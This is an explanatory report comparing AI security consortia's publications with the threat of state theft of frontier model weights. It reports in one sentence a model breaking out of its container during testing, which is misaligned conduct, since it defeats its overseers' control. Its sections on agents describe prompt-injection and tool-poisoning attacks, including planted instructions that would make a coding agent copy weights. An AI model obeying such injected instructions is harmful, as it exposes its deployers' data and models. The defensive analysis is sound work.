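# Why industry AI security consortia focus on supply chains and applications rather than state theft of model weights

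## Model weights, state attackers and industry consortia

Companies that build, sell and use AI have set up several consortia to jointly write guidance, tools and standards for securing AI systems. Most of what these consortia publish helps users check that a model file is genuine, keep AI agents (systems that act through software tools instead of only answering in text) from doing damage, or manage risk inside a company. Little of it concerns stopping a foreign intelligence service from copying a leading model, even though some of the companies that fund the consortia own the models such a service would most want.

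### What a thief would take

A large language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers. The program specifies the architecture, meaning which numbers are multiplied together and in what order. The numbers, called weights, start out roughly random, and training adjusts them gradually, using an enormous amount of text, until the model's predictions become good. Everything the trained model can do, from writing code to answering chemistry questions, depends on their final values. For a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, the file runs to terabytes.

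The reason to steal that file is that training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, makes this argument, drawing on interviews with 32 people from AI companies, the security industry and government. Producing weights takes computing power, data and expertise, and RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are fragments of text averaging about three quarters of a word. At that rate, the money that trained GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Both models are long out of date, but the gap between training and running costs doesn't depend on them.

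Stealing the weights also lets a thief avoid the developer's controls. A developer that keeps its weights private sells access through an interface, where it can log requests, block dangerous ones and close accounts. It can't do any of this with a copy running on someone else's machines. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help much either, because anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away.

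A stolen model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has moved on to a better one, so the risk of misuse remains even if the model soon becomes outdated. When Rodriguez and Harris (2024) raised the problem of outdated models in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led the RAND work, agreed that it somewhat reduces the concern about economic competition, though a theft might still be worth years of progress to a country that is behind.

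RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. A Meta model leaked in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral leaked in early 2024. Both leaked through people the developers had given access to, so neither case is evidence about state theft. The public record is a poor guide to state operations, since many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced ones they knew of had never become public.

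Algorithmic insights, such as training methods and architectures, are also worth stealing and may be more valuable than weights. In a second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the computers and engineers to use it. RAND started with weights partly because they looked easier to defend. Terabytes of data are hard to move unnoticed, and few people need to read the whole file, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture.

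None of this applies to open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. RAND excluded these models from its analysis.

### Theft and distillation

Someone can copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, they send a strong model many prompts, collect the answers, and train a different model on them. They need a model to train and the computing power to train it. The second model gains some of the first one's skill, limited by what the answers reveal.

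Recent public alarm has mostly been about distillation. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI warned that Chinese AI companies were distilling American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The warning concerned six firms, which drew on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

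Distillation and weight theft call for different defences. A distiller can be a paying customer, so the developer has to spot suspicious accounts and limit what they can extract. Weight theft means copying a closed model's weights out of its developer's control, so the developer has to secure its storage, networks, buildings and staff. However, RAND includes distillation in its list of 38 routes to a model's weights, and its scope covers "mimicry" as well as copying, so a promise to address "model theft" may refer to either threat.

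### Confidentiality and integrity

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality from integrity. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can read or copy something. If a stranger photographs a patient's medical file, the file loses its confidentiality even though its contents are unchanged. Integrity means that nobody has altered something without authorisation. A phone's software update, for example, is not secret and anyone may download it, but the phone must reject a version that a criminal has changed. The vendor therefore attaches a cryptographic signature, which the phone checks before installing the update.

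Model signing applies the same mechanism to model files. A hospital that downloads a signed model can confirm who released it and that the file is unchanged. The signature does not prevent copying, and a stolen copy passes the same check because it is identical to the original.

Still, the two properties are connected in practice, because a failure of integrity often makes theft possible. In an attack that began in 2019, a group that investigators link to Russia's foreign intelligence service planted a hidden entry point in updates from the software company SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the attackers then selected more than 200 of these organisations, including Microsoft and several US government departments, and copied emails and documents for about 14 months.

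Work on the AI supply chain (the data, code, models, tools and hosting that go into an AI system, and their suppliers) is therefore relevant to weight theft. By a simple count, four of the 38 routes on RAND's list run through suppliers or tampered components. The others include bribed employees, stolen passwords, wiretaps and armed break-ins, and in RAND's view, strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another.

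RAND's report had the opposite gap, covering the confidentiality of weights but leaving integrity for others to address. The more recent *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a frontier developer's most critical assets against the most capable states.

### How RAND grades attackers and defences

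How well a developer must guard its model weights depends on who might try to steal them. RAND defines two matching scales, operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), which grades an attacking operation by its people, time and money, and security level (SL1 to SL5), which grades a system by the class of operation it can withstand.

| Level | Attacking operation (OC) | Rough resources for one operation | What a system at this security level (SL) can do |
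|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely stop amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely stop most untargeted or moderate-effort attacks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far less money but real access | Likely stop syndicates and insiders |
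| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Likely stop most such operations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure | Plausibly stop most such operations |

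State attackers, meaning intelligence or military services and the groups that work for them, belong mainly in the bottom two rows. Those rows differ in the priority a state gives an operation as much as in the attacker's skill. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. A developer's exposure therefore depends on how badly a government wants its model, which the developer cannot observe.

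The wording in the last column also weakens in the final row, from "likely" to "plausibly". The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

RAND gave each security level a benchmark, which is a list of concrete measures, but did not offer these lists as a compliance standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety policy, which aligns its levels with RAND's "security goals and principles" but expressly not with the benchmarks. Two companies can therefore cite the same level and have different measures in place.

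Even so, the scale remains in common use in 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied both halves of it to the protection of algorithmic know-how in July, and the draft by Thiergart and colleagues is named after its top level. Press coverage uses it too. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relayed a December 2026 *Financial Times* report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. By RAND's definitions, that means protection against criminals and insiders at best, and not against either category of state attacker. Anthropic had acknowledged in an August risk report that its measures would not suffice against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

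### The consortia

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is the broadest body devoted to AI security. The international standards organisation OASIS Open hosts it and announced it on 18 July 2024. Its founding sponsors, paying members with a say in governance, included Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM, Intel and PayPal at the top tier and Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco and OpenAI at lower tiers. The launch announcement listed "model theft" first among the risks in the coalition's scope (OASIS Open, 2024), but none of CoSAI's first three workstreams was devoted to it. They covered the software supply chain, preparing defenders for AI-assisted attacks, and risk governance. CoSAI has since added a fourth, on the design of AI agents.

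Three older security organisations added AI to their existing work. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in August 2020. OpenSSF's members are mostly technology companies and banks that depend on open-source code. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a largely volunteer-run non-profit dating from 2001, began its generative AI work in 2023 with a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit from 2008 that brings together cloud providers, their customers and auditors, opened an AI Safety Initiative in December 2023 with partners including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

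The newest body, the Open Secure AI Alliance, started in July 2026, also under the Linux Foundation. Its partners come from cloud computing, cybersecurity, business software, open-source foundations and AI research, and they build defensive models and tools that anyone can inspect and run. The alliance's page *AI security has to be built in the open* presents open weights as one of the foundations of secure AI, so keeping weights secret is hardly a natural project for it.

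The Frontier Model Forum is a different kind of consortium because its members all develop large models and own most of the weights at issue. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit in July 2023. *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony that the Forum's executive director gave to US legislators in 2026, lists those four, Amazon and Meta as members.

Joint work on state theft does exist elsewhere. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The draft's acknowledgements name Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who welcomed CoSAI's launch on the company's behalf in 2024, and OpenAI's chief information security officer. The question is therefore why the large standing coalitions publish mainly on supply chains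 and applications when the same companies take part in both kinds of effort.

### Three candidate explanations

The first possible explanation is members' interests. A consortium works on what its sponsors want, and most sponsors sell or deploy AI but have no frontier weights to lose. Their products benefit from signed files and safer agents, but not from better protection of OpenAI's weights. The Frontier Model Forum is the natural test of this explanation because all its members hold frontier weights. If members' interests are the main reason, the Forum should behave differently from other consortia.

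Consortia may also publish little about weight theft because the material is sensitive. A detailed public account of how a developer guards its weights would help people trying to steal them, and the law may limit what competitors can tell one another. If this explanation is right, work on weight theft exists but circulates privately, and a count of publications understates it.

The remaining possible explanation is that companies leave state theft of weights to governments. Intelligence agencies know how other states' services operate and have powers that companies lack, such as vetting staff for security clearances, so companies might reasonably do this. If this explanation is right, government guidance and programmes should cover what the consortia's papers leave out.

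## What the broad security coalitions have published

CoSAI is the fairest test of whether the broad coalitions neglect weight theft because it deals only with AI security, listed "model theft" among its concerns at launch, and dates its publications, so they can be counted. Between June 2025 and early October 2026 it published 14 papers, frameworks and tools. One of them, a catalogue of risks, has an entry on copying a closed model, which originated at Google.

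### CoSAI's output since June 2025

CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), the first in the series, came out in June 2025 and surveys what can go wrong in the data, models, applications and hosting behind an AI system. *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) followed in July and helps corporate security teams choose among the many existing frameworks. CoSAI published a set of principles for designing secure AI agents two days later, according to its *Security Guidance*.

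In September Google donated the data behind its Secure AI Framework, according to CoSAI's *News & Blogs*. The data fed into CoSAI's Risk Map, a catalogue that matches AI risks to controls. The same month, CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explained how developers should sign model files and users should check them. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) followed in October. Its sample playbooks cover poisoned training data, which an attacker has altered to change a model's behaviour, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) presented the signing and incident response papers together as help for organisations securing their own AI systems.

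In 2026 the emphasis moved to agents. CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), approved in January, covers an open standard, developed at Anthropic, for connecting models and agents to outside tools and data. In February, Cisco donated Project CodeGuard, which is for securing AI-written code (CoSAI, *News & Blogs*). In a review of its second year, CoSAI (2026) listed three more papers from the spring. One describes swarms of agents already at work in companies, another covers agents' identities and access rights, and the third is a framework for deciding whether the model provider, the cloud provider or the application team is responsible for a failure.

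CoSAI has kept to this course since August 2026. That month it published a post urging companies to treat agents as insider threats. The post opened with an episode from Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, in which a researcher learned from an unexpected email that the model had broken out of its container. In September CoSAI published a paper on zero trust, the design pattern in which a system checks every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. It applied the pattern to what it called "the newest category of insider threat: the AI system itself". It also released a second version of the MCP guidance that month, after audiences kept asking how authority passes when an agent acts for a user through several intermediaries. In October CoSAI introduced a maturity model for checking the integrity of AI files. Its motivating example is a team that puts an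 unsigned model from a public hub into production and learns of a vulnerability months later.

The table shows what each output mainly protects, which attacker it assumes and who should act on it. An output counts as protecting weights from copying only if it treats copying as a separate threat and attaches controls to it. Passing references don't count, nor does extraction through queries, which is distillation. An attacker counts as a state only if the text names one. The rows for the supply chain, defenders, signing and first MCP papers are based on their full texts, the Risk Map row on Google's version, and the other rows on CoSAI's own descriptions.

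| Date | CoSAI output | What it mainly protects | Assumed attacker | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2025 | Supply-chain risks and controls | Integrity of data, models, code and hosting | Data poisoners, compromised suppliers, malicious insiders | Executives, security staff and AI engineers |
| Jul 2025 | Preparing defenders | A company's AI systems and data | Prompt injectors, people who copy a model through queries, attackers who use AI | Corporate security teams |
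| Jul 2025 | Principles for agents | Systems an agent can reach | Not specified | Designers of agents |
| Sep 2025 | Risk Map | Models (including against copying), data and applications | Outsiders, insiders, hijacked insider accounts | Developers and users of models |
| Sep 2025 | Signing | Integrity and origin of model files | Anyone who alters a file between training and use | Developers and users of models |
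| Oct 2025 | Incident response | AI systems in operation | Data poisoners, prompt injectors, people who copy a model through queries | Corporate security teams |
| Jan 2026 | MCP security | Credentials, data and tools that agents use | Malicious tool servers, prompt injectors, dishonest administrators | Developers and security staff who connect agents to tools |
| Feb 2026 | Project CodeGuard | Code written with AI | Not specified | Software developers |
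| Mar 2026 | Future of agentic security | Companies that run many agents | Not specified | Companies that deploy agents |
| Apr 2026 | Agent identity and access | Systems and data an agent can reach | Not specified | Companies that deploy agents |
| May 2026 | Shared responsibility | The AI system as a whole | Not specified | Model providers, cloud providers, application teams |
| Sep 2026 | Zero trust | A company's systems | The AI system itself | Corporate security teams |
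| Sep 2026 | MCP security, version 2 | Credentials, data and tools that agents use | As in the first version | As in the first version, and auditors |
| Oct 2026 | Artifact integrity maturity model | Integrity and origin of model files | Anyone who tampers with a model on its way to the user | Teams that deploy models |

Nine of the 14 publications mainly protect the systems, data and code that surround a model, and three mainly protect the integrity of models and what goes into them. The shared responsibility framework divides up duties, and the Risk Map covers nearly everything, including copying. None of the 14 presents a state as the attacker, whether in the full text or in CoSAI's description. Ten address only organisations that deploy AI or build applications around it, four also address companies that train models, and none is written solely for frontier developers.

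Some of these codes are judgement calls. The incident response framework is the closest call, because CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025) lists extraction attempts that "steal proprietary AI capabilities" among the threats the framework covers. But CoSAI generally uses "extraction" to mean reconstructing a model from its answers. Recoding the framework would give two exceptions out of 14, and the pattern would still hold.

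CoSAI's scope does not exclude state theft of model weights. Each of the four papers in the full-text group ends with the same statement, which commits CoSAI to protecting AI systems against "unauthorized access, tampering, or misuse". Stealing a developer's weights is plainly unauthorized access. The statement lists bias, misinformation, deepfakes and several other subjects as out of scope, but not theft.

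In July 2026 CoSAI named eight special interest and drafting groups, none of them devoted to the theft of model weights. They worked on zero trust, telemetry (the data that running systems report about themselves), the Risk Map, AI-assisted coding, shared responsibility and compliance, agent development, agent credentials, and agents that handle images and sound as well as text. CoSAI also announced three forthcoming papers. All three appeared by early October, and none concerned weight theft.

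### Weights in the supply-chain paper

The supply-chain paper covers how a model is trained as well as how customers use it, so it had the most room to discuss weight theft. CoSAI's introduction describes weights as embodying the "intelligence" of an AI system, but CoSAI worries that someone might change them. An attacker could alter a few weights in storage or in transit, with little visible effect until the changes pass some threshold and the model's behaviour shifts sharply.

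CoSAI sorts the threats into eight tables with 36 rows in total. For "Model Weight Tampering", it describes the harm as misbehaviour under particular conditions and recommends cryptographic signatures and access controls on model storage. No row covers copying the weights.

The paper's examples make this emphasis clearer. In one, a malicious insider alters a recently saved checkpoint, a copy of the model partway through training, and then forces the training run to restart from it. Anyone who can overwrite a checkpoint can usually read it too, so the same insider could steal the model, but CoSAI considers only the sabotage. In its discussion of poisoned data, it calls for thorough logging of all write operations across the development infrastructure. Such logs would record the sabotage but not the theft, because copying a file only requires reading it. Where an application communicates with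 a model over a network, CoSAI wants the connection secured to preserve "both data confidentiality and model integrity". That phrase mentions confidentiality only for the data, not for the model.

CoSAI mentions the copying of models in passing. It notes that a weakness anywhere in a hosting company's supply chain could compromise a model's "integrity or confidentiality", that failed controls in a company's own data centre could expose its models, and that a badly configured cloud system could expose model parameters, which include the weights. None of these remarks leads to a separate threat entry. However, CoSAI also recommends strict limits on access to models, monitoring and audit logs, which would make a developer's models harder to steal as well as harder to sabotage.

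A paper on supply chains will naturally focus on tampering, since a buyer needs to know that what arrives is what the supplier sent, and theft from the supplier doesn't change that. This paper's emphasis alone is therefore weak evidence that CoSAI neglects theft. Its assessment of other organizations' frameworks is stronger evidence. CoSAI compared Google's framework, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the non-profit MITRE, and Microsoft's classification of AI security bugs, and found critical gaps in all three. It said they paid too little attention to where models come from, cryptographic integrity checks, and pre-trained models from untrusted sources. The comparison did not include RAND's report on weights, published the year before, or list protection against copying among the gaps.

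### A search for theft and states

The table shows how many times four terms occur in the four papers. Counting words is crude, but it helps catch relevant passages that aren't apparent from the headings.

| CoSAI paper | "theft" | "exfiltrate" or "exfiltration" | "nation-state" | "RAND" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain risks and controls (Jun 2025) | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparing defenders (Jul 2025) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
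| Signing (Sep 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MCP security (Jan 2026) | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

All 17 uses of "exfiltrate" or "exfiltration" refer to data or files other than model weights, such as customer records leaking through a manipulated model or private files that a malicious tool sends to its owner. The nine uses of "theft" in the MCP paper refer to stolen credentials, access tokens, data and identities.

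The supply-chain paper uses the word "theft" once, in describing CoSAI's plans for model signing, which it expected to help in "preventing tampering and IP theft". Signing does little about theft, because it does not prevent copying. Three months later, in the signing paper, CoSAI made the narrower claim that signing lets a developer assert ownership of its models and detect unauthorized distribution. Its example was a company that releases a model and falsely attributes it to someone else. Signatures do help against that kind of impersonation, but a state service that had copied a model for its own use would have no reason to attempt it.

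Searching for related terms turns up a little more. In the defenders paper, CoSAI advises security teams to watch for people scraping a model's interface to reproduce what it can do, and suggests that testers try this themselves, but this is distillation rather than weight theft. CoSAI's list of assets that defenders must protect begins with proprietary algorithms, internal intellectual property and training data. A generous reader could count weights as intellectual property, but CoSAI does not name them.

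Even when two of the papers cite the SolarWinds attack, they don't mention its link to Russian intelligence. CoSAI's signing paper uses the attack to show what happens when attackers can sign malicious files as if they were genuine, and the defenders paper cites it to show that supply chains are a major route for breaches.

The most capable attacker in the four papers appears in the MCP paper's discussion of trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. CoSAI recommends running agents' tool connections inside them to protect against dishonest administrators and other customers on the same hardware. It notes that they do not stop sophisticated attacks from the host machine, including certain physical attacks on the hardware, but does not discuss those attacks further. An attacker able to carry them out would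 sit near the top of RAND's scale. Leaving them there is reasonable in advice for a company connecting a chatbot to its calendar, but it would be a serious omission in advice for a company guarding frontier weights.

Published incidents may partly explain this. CoSAI's MCP paper cites a flaw at the software company Asana that mixed data between customers and affected up to 1,000 businesses, and a vulnerable WordPress plugin on more than 100,000 sites. The defenders paper mentions Samsung engineers pasting confidential source code into ChatGPT. Incidents like these give writers material and readers a reason to act. No public case exists of a state stealing frontier weights, so a working group that bases its guidance on documented incidents would tend to leave out that threat, whatever its sponsors wanted.

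### The Model Exfiltration entry

The exception among CoSAI's outputs is its Risk Map, which has an entry on "Model Exfiltration" taken from Google. CoSAI built the map from the one in Google's Secure AI Framework and from Google's *Risks*, which describes 15 risks. *Risks* defines model exfiltration as the unauthorized appropriation of a model, either to replicate what it does or to extract intellectual property.

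Google separates this risk from "Model Reverse Engineering", its name for cloning a model by studying its inputs and outputs. The two entries have different defences. Against cloning, Google recommends controlling who can use the application. Against exfiltration it recommends three controls:

- keeping an inventory of models and data, so that the owner knows what copies exist and where;
- controlling who can get at them;
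- using machine-learning tools whose default settings are secure.

Google's guidance on model exfiltration is the clearest treatment of copied weights in any of CoSAI's outputs, and it distinguishes theft from distillation. But it is thin, because Google recommends the same three controls against tampering with a model's source, where it adds a fourth for checking integrity. An organisation that had followed the advice on tampering would have nothing left to do about exfiltration.

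Google describes attacks by insiders, outsiders who have taken over a privileged insider's account, intruders in a cloud system, and people with physical access to a device that runs a model. State services and criminals could both use any of these routes, but Google mentions neither. Its real-world example is the 2023 leak of Meta's Llama, which was not a state operation.

Google also writes that the file size of a generative model is "fairly modest and not a major obstacle" to stealing it, while RAND saw size as a help to defenders. Both can be right because they have different models in mind. A model small enough to run on a phone fits on a memory stick, but moving a frontier model's weights is much harder to hide. Google's remark could lead readers concerned about the theft of frontier models to give up on one of the more promising defences.

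### The other coalitions

OpenSSF's main contribution is the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, a common format for signatures on model files, which OpenSSF presents as a way for organisations to verify the integrity and origin of the files they use. According to CoSAI's signing paper, NVIDIA has shipped every model in its public catalogue with such a signature since March 2025. In an April post, OpenSSF also described how signature checks can protect a model's recipient against supply-chain risks when someone uploads the model to a hub, picks it for an application, or uses it as the starting point for another model.

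OpenSSF's work is not independent of CoSAI's, however. CoSAI recommends OpenSSF's format, and OpenSSF is working with CoSAI to add details to it, such as a model's training data sources. By July 2026 CoSAI had also brought OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance onto its Technical Steering Committee, with the stated aim of aligning their efforts. If these bodies all focus on similar subjects, that is partly because they plan together, so their agreement should count for less than it would if they worked separately.

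The Open Secure AI Alliance's SAFE guidelines are an unlikely place for advice on secrecy, given the alliance's commitment to open weights.

The Cloud Security Alliance came closer to the subject in May 2026, when it published notes on the theft of model intellectual property. That term also covers capabilities copied through distillation, so the notes are better evidence of interest in theft generally than in theft by foreign intelligence services.

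OWASP's 2023 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications ended with "Model Theft", which OWASP later dropped as a separate entry. The entry covered the unauthorized copying of models by malicious actors or "APTs" (advanced persistent threats), a trade term mostly used for state-backed groups, so it came closer to naming state theft of model weights than any of CoSAI's four papers.

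In the 2025 edition, OWASP folded model theft into a new entry called "Unbounded Consumption", which also absorbed denial of service, meaning attacks that overload a system until it stops working. OWASP groups these attacks because overloading a system, running up its owner's bills and cloning its model all exploit applications that let users make excessive and uncontrolled queries. This grouping is sound for attacks that work through queries, but it leaves little room for theft by other means. The entry still includes advice to restrict access to model repositories and training environments, but that advice is now among the measures for limiting usage.

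The change is easier to understand given that OWASP's list is for people who build applications on language models. Many of them rent access to a model, so they can limit queries but have no weights to protect. The newer risks to these developers come from agents, and OWASP has responded with a separate list of ten risks for MCP, which is still in beta. In *The OWASP MCP Top 10*, Algis reported more than 30 newly catalogued vulnerabilities in MCP software within 60 days.

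## What signing, agent controls and risk maps protect

Model signing is the easiest of the coalitions' products to try, because anyone can install the software and run it on any model. It exists because someone who downloads a model from a public hub can't tell by looking at its billions of weights that an attacker has changed a few. When Google (2025) introduced its signing project, it advised users to ask "can I trust this model?" before relying on one.

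### How a developer signs a model

OpenSSF published its signing format in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that one signature covers everything a model needs, including its weights, configuration files and datasets. For example, a model might have 30 weight files of five gigabytes each, known as shards, plus a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Signing and checking these 32 files takes five steps.

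1. The developer's signing program computes a hash of each file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows how to construct a different file that gives it too.
2. The program lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, which is only a few kilobytes long.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key. One signature is enough for 150 gigabytes, because any change to a shard changes its hash, which then no longer fits the manifest.
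4. The developer publishes the model along with a small separate file that holds the manifest and the signature. The model files themselves stay as they were.
5. A user who has downloaded everything runs the verification program. It hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature with the developer's public key.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes step 4, which packages the manifest and signature in one envelope so that users have only one extra file to handle.

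The weak point is the private key, since anyone who steals it can sign as the developer. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a developer or an automated training job proves its identity through an existing login and receives a certificate that stays valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also logs the signature and certificate, so a company can spot models that a rogue employee has signed in its name. Companies can instead manage their own keys, and version 1.1.1 of the signing package, documented in *Model Signing*, also works with keys on dedicated hardware.

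Model hubs can run the check when a developer uploads a model and show the result on the model's page. Users can then trust the hub or repeat the check themselves. HiddenLayer, an AI security company that helped develop the format, reports that Google's model hub Kaggle is adopting it.

CoSAI wants developers to go beyond the procedure above, which is the first of three maturity levels in its *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains* (2025). At level 2, a chain of signatures links a model to the components it came from. At level 3, the developer signs structured claims, for example about a model's performance or legal compliance, which a company's software can automatically check against the company's policies. A signature shows who made a claim, which is useful when something goes wrong, but it doesn't show that the claim is true.

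### One changed byte and thirty copied shards

If an attacker breaks into the hub and changes one byte in a model shard, the shard's hash changes and verification fails. If the attacker also puts the new hash in the manifest, the signature check fails because the developer signed the old manifest. The attacker could sign the altered manifest with another key, which would produce a valid signature from someone other than the developer, so the Sigstore verification command makes users state whose signature they expect. The attacker's best remaining option is to delete the signature file, which works against anyone willing to run an unsigned model.

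If an attacker breaks into the developer's own storage and copies all 32 files without altering them, every hash still matches, and the signature passes on the attacker's machines just as it would on a customer's. The attacker can use the signature file to confirm that all 150 gigabytes arrived intact, or discard it, since the model runs the same without it. The check doesn't alert the developer to the theft, because it runs on the attacker's machines.

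CoSAI claims that signing helps developers detect unauthorized distribution. This could be true if an exact copy appeared in public, because the developer could match its hashes. But converting weights to a lower numerical precision, which is routinely done to make models cheaper to run, changes every shard and therefore every hash. And if a thief keeps the copy private, the developer has no files to check.

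### What agent controls protect

A shop might give an AI agent access to its mailbox and customer database to answer complaints. An attacker could then send a complaint that includes an instruction to email the customer list to an outside address. Because the model receives the shop's instructions and the attacker's email as text in the same prompt, it may follow the attacker's instruction. This is prompt injection, which Google traces to the "blurry boundary" between instructions and input data.

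Attackers can also hide instructions in a tool's description, which the agent reads to learn what the tool does. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) describe both attacks in *Systematization of Knowledge*, their survey of MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools. They add that once a model can act, its mistakes are no longer clearly distinct from security breaches, since a false belief can lead an agent to do something nobody authorised, even without an attacker. CoSAI's MCP guidance sorts nearly 40 threats into 12 categories. It groups prompt injection and tool poisoning together as failures to separate data from control, according to CoSAI's *Securing the AI Agent Revolution*.

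Input filters can stop some injected instructions. Most of the other controls limit the harm when one gets through, and the main one is restricting the agent's permissions. Google's *Controls* recommends giving an agent only the tools and authority its task needs, and adjusting both to the user's current request. An agent that fills in a form, for example, should see only the information that belongs in the form. Google also recommends that users approve any action that alters their data and that companies log what their agents do.

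Identity controls determine whose authority an agent acts on. An agent that uses an employee's login can reach everything the employee can, and the logs then don't show which of them acted. CoSAI's *Who's Minding the Agent* therefore recommends that each agent have its own verifiable identity, with credentials that cover one task and expire soon afterwards. When the agent calls another service, that service should not pass the agent's access token to the next one. CoSAI's *After RSAC 2026* advises exchanging the token for a new one at every boundary between systems that don't automatically trust each other, and attributes the Asana data leak to a failure of this kind.

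Good identity checks would not have prevented the shop's leak, because its agent had legitimate reasons to read the customer database and to send email. Ian Molloy of IBM, who co-leads the CoSAI workstream on agents, said in CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research* that "credentials can be correct while outcomes are still harmful". To prevent the leak, the shop would have had to restrict what the agent could do with its access, for instance by letting it look up one customer at a time and reply only to the person who wrote in.

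All these measures protect the customer records, files and accounts of the company that deploys the agent. If the shop rents its model from a provider, the weights sit in the provider's data centre and the agent only exchanges text with the model. Even if the shop followed every recommendation, the weights would be no harder to steal. Consistent with this, Google assigns all of its agent controls to "model consumers", meaning those who build products on models.

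### Agents inside a frontier developer

Agent controls may also help protect model weights when the company deploying the agent owns the weights. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that frontier companies already use AI models for coding and that many aim to automate AI research. An agent doing that work may be able to reach the systems where the weights are stored.

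An attacker could plant instructions in a comment in an outside software library. When an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a problem in that library, the agent reads the comment. If the agent runs under the engineer's login, it can read any stored copies of a model that the engineer can, and the planted instructions can tell it to start copying them. This would give the attacker much the same access as stealing the engineer's password. Google's risk map lists hijacked insider accounts among the routes to a model's weights, and also warns that flaws in software connected to a model can give attackers unauthorized access to the model.

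The coalitions' agent guidance gives frontier weights some protection, even though nobody wrote it for that purpose. An agent with its own identity and no permission to read stored weights can't copy them, even if an attacker injects instructions to do so. Credentials that expire give an attacker less time, and logs give the security team a chance to notice the attack.

How much the guidance protects depends on how strictly a developer applies it. A shop can probably tolerate an agent that leaks one customer's address a year. A developer can't tolerate even one theft of its weights, because a successful copy is permanent, so it needs stricter controls than general guidance for companies has to require. Even if the agents are well guarded, a state intelligence service can use other means, such as recruiting an engineer.

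### Who answers for which risk

Shared responsibility comes from cloud computing, where the cloud company secures its data centre and each customer secures what it puts there. Microsoft has extended the idea to AI, dividing duties according to whether the customer buys a finished application, a platform to build on, or plain computing infrastructure. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) expands earlier three-layer schemes to five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model provider. Its central rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party.

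CoSAI illustrates the division of responsibility with a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model provider is responsible for how vulnerable the model is to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for keeping customers' systems isolated from one another. The application developer is responsible for guardrails and for limiting what the chatbot can access, and the company that deployed it is responsible for classifying the data and planning for incidents. CoSAI expects that without such a division, they would blame one another.

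Accountability also shifts with how independently an agent acts. If a person starts every action, the company using the agent is accountable. If the agent carries out plans that people approve or supervise, accountability moves to the application developer. If people only step in for exceptions or review the results afterwards, the supplier of the agent platform shares accountability.

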